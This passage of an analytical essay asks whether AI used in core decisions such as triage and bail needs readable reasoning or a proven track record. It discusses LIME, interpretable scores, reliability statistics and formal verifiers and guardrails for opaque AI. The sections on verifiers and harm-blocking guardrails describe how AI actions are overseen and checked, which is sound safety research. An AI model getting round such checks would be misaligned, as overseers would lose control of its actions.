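LIME, a widely used method, works in roughly this way. It creates many variations of one case, records what the opaque model f does with each, and looks for a simple formula g that makes the following total as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how far the formula departs from the model, with πₓ giving more weight to variations close to the actual case x. Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas. The formula may fit well near that case and badly elsewhere. In Babic and Cohen's example, one such formula closely matches the network for applicants with an LSAT score of about 165. At 175, it implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, while the network requires about 3.4. An applicant who trusted the formula could reapply with a 3.2 and be surprised to fail again.

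Babic and Cohen think that fitting a separate formula to each applicant's case, as defenders of LIME might suggest, makes the problem worse. They compare it to someone who tells a man they are turning him down because he is under six feet tall, and a month later is dating someone who is 5'8". The explanation fitted the first case, but it can't have been the real reason. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they make clear that they do not mean an algorithm chooses to deceive.

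Insincere reasons can also hide discrimination. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never mentions remorse when the defendant is white. Each explanation looks acceptable by itself, and only a comparison across many cases reveals the problem.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve a doctor's working understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. These benefits are possible, but explanations like these hardly improved people's decisions in most of the experiments Buijsman discusses.

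Babic and Cohen object mainly to using approximations to explain opaque models, rather than to the demand for visible reasoning itself. They would not ban opaque models, and they note that many of the AI medical devices cleared by US regulators already use them. But they want developers to start from models that people can read and to justify any departure. For donor organs and criminal justice, they would consider requiring readable models even if that meant losing some accuracy. A hospital that accepts their argument can use a model it can read, or it can admit that it has no explanation and rely on trials. It should not present an approximation as the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought is a different case because the model itself writes it before answering, and whether it gives the real reasons has to be tested separately.

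### The double standard

People rely on doctors and judges without being able to observe their thinking. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), argues that critics of opaque AI therefore apply a double standard. It criticises a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which held that no AI system should substantially affect someone's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. No one requires a judge to explain a decision this fully. Judges give reasons, but how their brains weighed the factors remains hidden, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. In three experiments reported by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

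Zerilli and colleagues want AI to give the kind of explanation that people give. A car insurer's system might list the factors that counted for and against a driver, or tell her that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Babic and Cohen would object that a list of factors may come from an approximation of the system rather than the system itself. Zerilli and colleagues would reply that human explanations are no better.

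A good deal of evidence supports that answer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. The pair on the far right was the choice of 40% of shoppers, and the pair on the far left of only 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

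Later experiments found people explaining choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of them, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In the other cases they justified the choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

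Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and choose their favourite. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to sample their favourite again and explain the choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* notes that many people miss such switches even when researchers take attention and engagement into account.

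These studies show that a sincere, fluent reason can be false, but not how often this happens in choices more deliberate than picking a jam, such as a doctor's decision whether to admit a patient. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might accurately report comparing the fabrics and still be unaware that the stockings' position decided the choice.

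Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if people were as opaque as machines, it would not follow that both need the same scrutiny. Human brains evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people have a fair idea of what the hidden part of a human decision may contain. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and can go wrong in ways no person would. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but the argument also applies to more ordinary harms such as discrimination, because a model may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

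The triage experiment at UT Southwestern gives Hill some support, since the models' biases were not the ones earlier research had led people to expect. But a psychiatric history was one of the details that swayed the models, and doctors are also known to take physical symptoms less seriously in psychiatric patients. So the hidden part of a model trained on human writing may be less alien than Hill assumes.

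Giving a reason can also change what a person does next. When researchers later showed people the same faces again, those who had explained a choice they never made tended to pick that face. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect with political opinions, and the altered opinions lasted at least a week, especially among people who had argued for them. A doctor who tells colleagues that she admits patients because of low blood oxygen will also face questions if she ignores low oxygen the next day. So a stated reason may be poor evidence of what caused a decision and still help people predict the next one. A post-hoc explanation of an algorithm has no such effect, because it doesn't change the algorithm. A language model's stated reason can influence the rest of the same text, but it doesn't change the weights, and a fresh run on the next patient starts without it.

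The objection also assumes that people should ask no more of a machine than they can get from a person. Babic and Cohen point out that it makes no sense to demand the impossible, which is a reason to excuse judges who cannot know their own motives. That excuse does not apply to a simple enough algorithm, because its real reasons are available. Engineers can also inspect and change an algorithm's design. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed and killed 189 people after an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down. One could explain that the system acted as if the nose were too high, but to prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design let a single faulty sensor trigger it.

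Zerilli and colleagues accept that the standard should rise with the stakes, and that a stricter standard could be justified for AI that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Their evidence is a good reason to stop treating human explanations as a gold standard, but a hospital could equally respond to it by checking its doctors more carefully rather than relaxing its checks on models.

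### How far a track record reaches

Both London and the reliabilists rest their case on evidence that a system works. How much that evidence can establish is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system has the same unknown probability p of failing on every case, and that its failures are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean trials at 95% confidence, one sets that chance to 5%:

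(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million, at the same confidence level, takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is a single failure. An emergency department that makes 200 triage decisions a day would need 41 years to reach three million. Even if a model had handled all 526,145 visits in the Montreal admissions data perfectly, that would only show a failure rate below about one in 175,000.

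Many decisions do not need such a low failure rate. If doctors wrongly send home one patient in 100, a trial with a few thousand patients can show whether a model does better, which is the comparison London asks for. The requirement is much harder to meet when a single failure would be catastrophic, or when one model decides so many cases that even a tiny failure rate harms many people.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied software with such demanding requirements. Aircraft designers had set targets of around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a long clean record is surprisingly weak evidence that an equally long future will also be clean. If someone starts out thinking every value of p equally likely, then after n clean trials the probability that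 the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is very close to one half when n is large. A million clean decisions would give that person only about even odds of another clean million. Evidence of good engineering raises the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no available combination of evidence was enough to validate software at these levels.

Real trials also tend to provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they are not fully independent. A developer might test a triage model three million times by writing 1,000 versions of each of 3,000 patient records. If the model fails on some rare condition, it will probably fail on all 1,000 versions of a record with that condition. In the worst case, the developer has only 3,000 independent trials and can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

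Adding a second system as a check has a similar problem. If two systems each miss one dangerous case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini discussed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models trained on much the same text have even more in common. And when every hospital uses the same model, its blind spots affect patients at all of them, while one doctor's blind spots affect only that doctor's patients.

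An average can also hide a serious error. Suppose a model wrongly sends home a kind of patient who makes up 5% of pneumonia cases, raising their risk of death from 5% to 20%. A trial puts 500 patients under the model's care and 500 under ordinary care. About 11% of patients in the pneumonia data died, so the ordinary group would have about 54 expected deaths. The model's error would add about four deaths to its group, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about seven. The trial would probably not reveal the problem unless someone examined those patients separately, and even then each group would include only about 25 of them.

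All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. A difference between them is called distribution shift. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of case, which makes up one in ten million of the population the test cases are drawn from. Three million trials would then show no failures about 74% of the time. If a specialist clinic starts using the model and one in 100 of its patients is of that kind, the failure rate there is 1%, or ten thousand times the limit the trials seemed to establish. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. An update to the model or to hospital practice can also change reliability at a single site, and a language model can give different answers to the same case on different runs.

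London proposes continuing to audit systems after deployment. This works well when errors show up quickly and people can reverse them. In a core decision, the hospital may learn about the shift only after patients have died. Someone who can read the model, unlike someone relying on its track record, has a chance to spot the error before an affected patient arrives.

### Answers that anyone can check

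A track record matters much less when people can check each answer. If a stranger says that 8,633 is 89 times 97, multiplying the two numbers is enough to check the claim, even if the stranger guessed or has been wrong about everything else.

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported that month in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about data cannot, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

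The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. To use Lean, one writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. A small core program goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails. It applies the same rules whether the proof came from a professor or a neural network. People still have to make sure that the formal statement really expresses the conjecture, and they have to trust the core program, but both are far easier to inspect than a large language model. Human experts have also gone through this proof and understood it, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

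A proof is a visible argument that the answer is right, but it need not show how the model found that answer. The search may have involved thousands of dead ends that nobody will read. People can therefore have excellent grounds for relying on outputs of this kind without seeing why the system produced them, which is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the premise. The counterexample matters for core decisions only if somebody can make those decisions checkable too.

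*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a way to trust an AI without seeing its reasoning, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and the specification defines, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For example, an opaque AI might propose a schedule for a power grid. The world model would contain the physics of the lines, and the specification would say that no line may carry more than its rated current. The operator would use the schedule only if the verifier approved it, and would not need to know how the AI produced it.

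The proof is only as reliable as the other two components. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems far too complex to model precisely. Proving that a drug is safe would require a model of the human body that nobody has. The proposal allows for weaker guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of harm, but a limit derived from a bad model may be badly wrong.

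In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to handle uncertainty about the world model. Their method keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and weighs each by the evidence for it. When an AI proposes an action, the method searches for a still-plausible hypothesis that predicts a high probability of harm. If that probability is too high, a guardrail blocks the action. This is more cautious than trusting a single model, but it gives a guarantee only if one of the hypotheses is close to the truth. The search may also be very hard for a realistic set of hypotheses. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the general approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme launched under Dalrymple's direction.

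### Why bail and triage have no such checker

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will return for trial and stay out of trouble until then. Checking that decision the way Lean checks a proof would require a world model that correctly predicts what this particular defendant will do if released. Anyone who had such a model would have little need for another AI to make the prediction.

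The outcome of a single case does not show whether the risk prediction was accurate. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court, so a needless detention never appears in the record as an error. If the judge releases him and he disappears, a prediction of a 10% risk may still have been correct, since it implies that about one in ten such defendants will disappear. Thousands of releases can show whether the percentages are accurate, but this again relies on a track record, and it covers only the people whom judges chose to release.

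People also disagree about what the specification should require, including how many defendants it is acceptable to detain to prevent one crime and what counts as treating different groups fairly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score cannot satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate. A verifier could check any one of these definitions, but the court would still have to choose which to use.

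Triage has the same difficulties. A patient who recovers in hospital might have recovered at home, and the two groups of doctors treating the premature baby disagreed about what to do even though they accepted the same risk estimate. A doctor could check a recommendation by examining the patient and working through the case again, but that takes as much effort as deciding without the model.

People can still check parts of such decisions. A hospital can use a simple program to reject any chemotherapy dose above a fixed maximum, which protects patients regardless of how dose-AI chose the dose. The program cannot determine whether a dose below the maximum is right for the patient.

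## Models simple enough to read in full

A court can use a bail model short enough for the judge to read, although it cannot check the model's prediction the way Lean checks a proof. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should make such decisions with interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin claims that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. She also claims that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure.

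### Following the whole calculation or only its parts

Researchers use the word "interpretable" loosely. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates two of its meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes sense by itself.

The logistic regression for pneumonia is decomposable, because the asthma weight is one number with a clear meaning. But few doctors could keep 46 weights in mind. Similarly, anyone can read a single branch of a decision tree, such as "blood pressure above 150", but not take in the whole tree when it has thousands of branches. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a very long list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

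Even a single readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

The difference matters for the argument about core decisions because decomposability supports visible reasoning, while simulatability supports predictable behaviour. A reviewer can spot a dangerous asthma weight in a model that is only decomposable, but the model must be simulatable for a person without a computer to predict what it will do with a particular patient.

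### Adding up a seizure score

Critically ill patients can have seizures that show only in their brain activity. Hospitals look for them with continuous EEG, which records that activity through electrodes on the scalp, but it takes a lot of staff time and equipment. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used 5,427 recordings to build a score called 2HELPS2B that estimates a patient's risk. Rudin was one of the team. The score has six items:

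- brief bursts of rhythmic discharges: 2 points
- isolated spikes or sharp waves: 1 point
- certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both: 1 point
- a repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second: 1 point
- extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern: 1 point
- an earlier seizure: 1 point

Suppose a woman is unconscious after a stroke and had a seizure two years ago. Her EEG shows discharges on the left side of her brain, repeating 2.5 times a second. She gets one point for the earlier seizure, one for the one-sided pattern and one for its speed. Her score of 3 means a 50% risk of seizure. If brief bursts of rhythmic discharges then appear, she gets two more points and her risk rises to 88%.

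The published risks follow a simple formula, where s is the score:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s))

Each extra point on the 2HELPS2B score multiplies the predicted odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) checked these predictions on 2,111 new patients.

| Score | Predicted risk | Had a seizure, 2017 data | Had a seizure, 2020 data |
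|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |

The 2020 study also recommended how long to monitor patients based on their score. One hour of EEG is enough for most patients who score 0, while those who score 1 need about 12 hours and those who score 2 or more need at least 24. A colleague who disagrees with the woman's 24 hours of monitoring can point to the item in her score that looks wrong.

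This simplicity slightly reduced performance. When Struck and colleagues gave a model 21 variables and non-integer weights, its AUC was 0.837, against 0.819 for the score. The score also shows only how the findings combine, not how a neurologist identifies the patterns in the EEG. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), which describes the method behind 2HELPS2B, notes that neurologists need extensive training to identify them.

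### Whether an explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues against relying on post-hoc explanations of opaque models. If a simple formula gave the same answer as the model in every case, people could use the formula and throw the model away. So as long as they still need the model, the formula must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model in one case out of ten.

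The logic holds for any explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. It does not apply to narrower statements such as "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt", which can be exactly true of an opaque model. A lender can also catch some of the errors by running the formula and the model on the same applicant and comparing the answers.

This check can't show whether they reached the same answer for the same reason, which is the more serious problem. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to its scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can reproduce many of the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.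 (Whether the scores treat Black defendants unfairly is a separate question, and a model can do so without using race.)

Some explanations contain too little information to be judged right or wrong. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

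### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example for the claim about accuracy is also COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
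3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

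The list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. The list is also less prone to data-entry mistakes because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Anyone can also see what is objectionable about the list, which predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record.

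However, this comparison does not test the list against the best machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The result does show that secrecy and 130 factors brought no gain in accuracy. For evidence on machine learning, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

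Readable models can end up more accurate because people can correct them. Rudin worked with New York's power company to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. On a fixed dataset, the methods she tried differed by at most 1%. But she told Quanta Magazine that when the engineers read one model, they saw that it relied on the number of neutral cables. This made no sense to them, and it led the team to a flaw in the database.

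### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin has a theory of why simple models so often do well. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is below some threshold. In symbols, if L(f) is the error of a model f, and f* is the best model of the type in question, the set is:

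R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

If the best model is wrong in 22% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 23% of cases.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise in the data lets many models reach about the same error. Two defendants can have the same age and record, yet only one is arrested again. No model given just those facts can be right about both, so a complicated model has little to gain. It may also fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases. If the set of models with similar error is large enough, a complicated model in it will often have a simpler counterpart that behaves almost identically. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions for proving that a simpler model exists before anyone has found it.

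A developer can train several very different kinds of model to get a rough idea of whether a Rashomon set is large. If they all do about equally well, an accurate simple model probably exists. Finding it may still take a hard search, as it did with CORELS.

The theory also creates a difficulty for people who want to read models, because it implies that there are many to choose from and they may disagree. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) examines generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model was of this broad type. Different training methods produced models that were equally accurate but sometimes contradicted one another. Models that used only a few inputs could also miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups. So a reviewer who reads one accurate model learns how that model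 decides, but may learn little about what makes patients die. A very short model can also hide a problem by leaving out the input that would have revealed it.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results mostly support Rudin on noisy tables, but the size of the gap between opaque and interpretable models depends on the dataset and on what counts as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, the best opaque model scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. On another, the best opaque model scored 0.638, a decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. One reason for large gaps is that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on interactions among many inputs (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026).

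*XNNTab* also presents its own method, which came within about 0.02 of the best opaque model on six of the seven datasets. But the method is a neural network, with an added component that splits its activations into features people can describe. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a similarly small gap, with an average accuracy of 82.87% on 55 datasets against 83.33% for the strongest opaque version. Its predictions are weighted votes among known cases. People can inspect the weights, but a large network works out which cases resemble each other. Both methods are closer to Lipton's decomposable models than to his simulatable ones, and nobody could run either by hand as they could 2HELPS2B. The models that come closest to the best opaque ones in these comparisons are therefore not simple enough to read in full.

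There is also no single readable method that a hospital could always pick. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into categories. Methods that aim for very small models also took much longer to train. They did not test opaque models, but they describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

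A small gap in accuracy can still matter when a model makes many decisions. A difference of 0.46 percentage points means 46 more errors in every 10,000 cases. Rudin made two proposals for the law, both milder than the strong version of the requirement because they would permit an opaque model that performs better. One would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, which is weaker, would make sellers of opaque models report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, but her experience was mainly with structured data.

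### Images, free text and open-ended work

The argument from noise applies only where chance affects the outcome. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so a more complicated model can keep getting better at recognising chairs. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network matches the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the similarities. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so they are not post-hoc explanations. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. Her group has applied the idea to mammograms and EEGs. A radiologist can see that the network matched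 a shadow to a particular earlier tumour, and can disagree with the match. But the network still calculates the similarity using learned numbers that nobody can read.

Free text is harder because it has no fixed list of facts. An AI agent that negotiates with a supplier or repairs a hospital's software also has no fixed list of possible actions, so there is nothing to assign points to. No readable model comes close to a large language model on such work. A hospital can follow Rudin's advice when it predicts pneumonia deaths from 46 recorded facts, but for open-ended work it has to do without a language model or find other grounds for relying on one.

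### Having a language model write the rules

A language model can also help with a core decision without making it. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a system called CLIPPER in which a language model writes rules that then run without it. In the main version for tables, a program picks up to 100 labelled cases, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly. The language model reads them and writes one rule as a few lines of code. The program tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight, which is roughly:

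weight = ½ × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of the data that the rule covers correctly and q is the share it covers wrongly, with harder cases counting for more. A rule with p = 30% and q = 10% gets a weight of about 0.55. The program repeats these steps, and the finished model adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case.

The typical result had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules. On seven data tables, with 1,200 training cases, CLIPPER was wrong 22.5% of the time, against 23.4% for an older rule-finding method given the same samples. With 2,000 cases, the older method did better if it could search all of them. CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text. On five collections of messages and reviews, it was wrong 16.4% of the time, against 26.0% for the older method, when both could only test whether certain words appeared.

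The language model seems to contribute knowledge about the world from its training, since the error rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in the tables with meaningless labels. That knowledge may include prejudices, but people can read the rules before anyone uses them. As with a proof, readers can check the rules without trusting the author, though they need to know the field to catch mistakes like the asthma rule. Kumar and colleagues warn that good benchmark results do not make the rules suitable for decisions about individuals.

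The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did something similar on a small scale. Kumar and colleagues note that the investigators worked with AI agents to write simple text-matching rules for sorting messages, in an investigation where AI readers had shown bias.

Other methods keep more of the original model's ability but leave part of the process opaque. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts a compact rule from a language model trained to classify text. To run the rule without that model, a separate network reads the text and answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and the rule combines the answers. In triage, one question might be whether the patient is short of breath. A nurse could not see how the network reached its answer, but could check it against the note or by looking at the patient. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) avoids the opaque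 network by using a language model to write small programs that each measure something about an image or text, and a decision tree makes the prediction from those measurements. Every step can be inspected, although a large tree built on many programs may still be too complex for anyone to follow as a whole.

### Whether seeing the workings helps people

A fully readable model helps only if people notice its flaws. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments to test this, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people saw its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments, and nearly all the predicted prices were the same across groups.

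The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gave a far too high price to an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. For ordinary apartments, seeing a simple formula did not make people follow the model more closely, although they would have done better by accepting its prices.

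In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the mistake, but the effect essentially disappeared when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They caution that they studied only one task, with participants who were not experts.

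Experts can also misunderstand a model. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that display what a model has learned. They often misread the charts and became too confident about deploying the model, even when the researchers had manipulated the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 others found similar confusion.

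But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading test case by reading the formula and seeing how much it added to the price for a bathroom. They were looking for a flaw, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. This supports having specialists search a readable model for dangerous weights before anyone uses it. Once the model is in use, a hospital could ask doctors for their own judgement before showing them the model's prediction, and warn them about unusual patients.

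Seeing the formula helped people predict the model's price when the model used only two facts. They guessed more accurately than everyone else, but people who saw a formula with all eight weights guessed the least accurately.

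## What predictable behaviour means and how it is measured

The apartment experiments measured predictability directly, by asking people to guess what price the model would give the next apartment. Researchers seldom test large language models this way. They usually measure something easier to automate, such as whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. "Predictable" now refers to at least five different properties.

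| Property | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same output | Run each case several times and compare the results |
| Stability | Harmless rewording leaves the output unchanged | Paraphrase each case and count the answers that change |
| Calibrated confidence | Answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time | Group answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right |
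| Expected failures | The system fails on the cases where people thought it would | Ask people beforehand which cases it will get right, then check |
| Bounded severity | No failure does more than a certain amount of harm | Record how bad each failure is, especially the worst |

The argument about core decisions depends on people being able to anticipate an AI's behaviour in each case. Only one of the five measures, expected failures, tests this. A triage model could do well on the other four and still misjudge patients any doctor would have considered easy.

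### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

Suppose a hospital can choose between two triage systems that are each 90% accurate. The erratic one has a 90% chance of assessing any given patient correctly each time it runs. The consistent one always assesses the same 90% of patients correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong.

If the hospital runs the erratic system eight times on one patient, the chance that all eight answers are right is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For the consistent system, it is 90%. Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one run succeeds. The erratic system scores higher on pass@k, with 99.999999% for eight runs compared with 90% for the consistent system.

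The difference disappears if the eight runs are for eight different patients chosen at random. Each patient has a one in ten chance of being someone the consistent system gets wrong, so both systems get all eight right 43% of the time. A hospital that ran its system once per patient would see about the same number of errors from either system.

The consistent system is much safer if the hospital can recognise the patients that system gets wrong. If they are all under two years old, for example, doctors can see those children instead, and the system will make no mistakes with anyone else. A single test also shows how the consistent system will always treat a given case, while the erratic system could get a case right today and still have a 10% chance of getting it wrong tomorrow.

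If nobody knows which patients the consistent system gets wrong, the erratic one is safer, provided the hospital can run it again before acting. On a yes-or-no question, two independent runs disagree for 18% of patients. If doctors decide those cases, the system decides the other 82% and is wrong about 1.2% of them. Taking the majority answer of five runs would make it right 99.1% of the time without any help from doctors. Rerunning the consistent system does not help, because it repeats its mistakes.

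Taking the majority result from several runs is often impossible when a system acts instead of advising, because an action such as deleting a database takes effect on the first run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

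### Why identical prompts give different answers

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Morph, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which the AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts.

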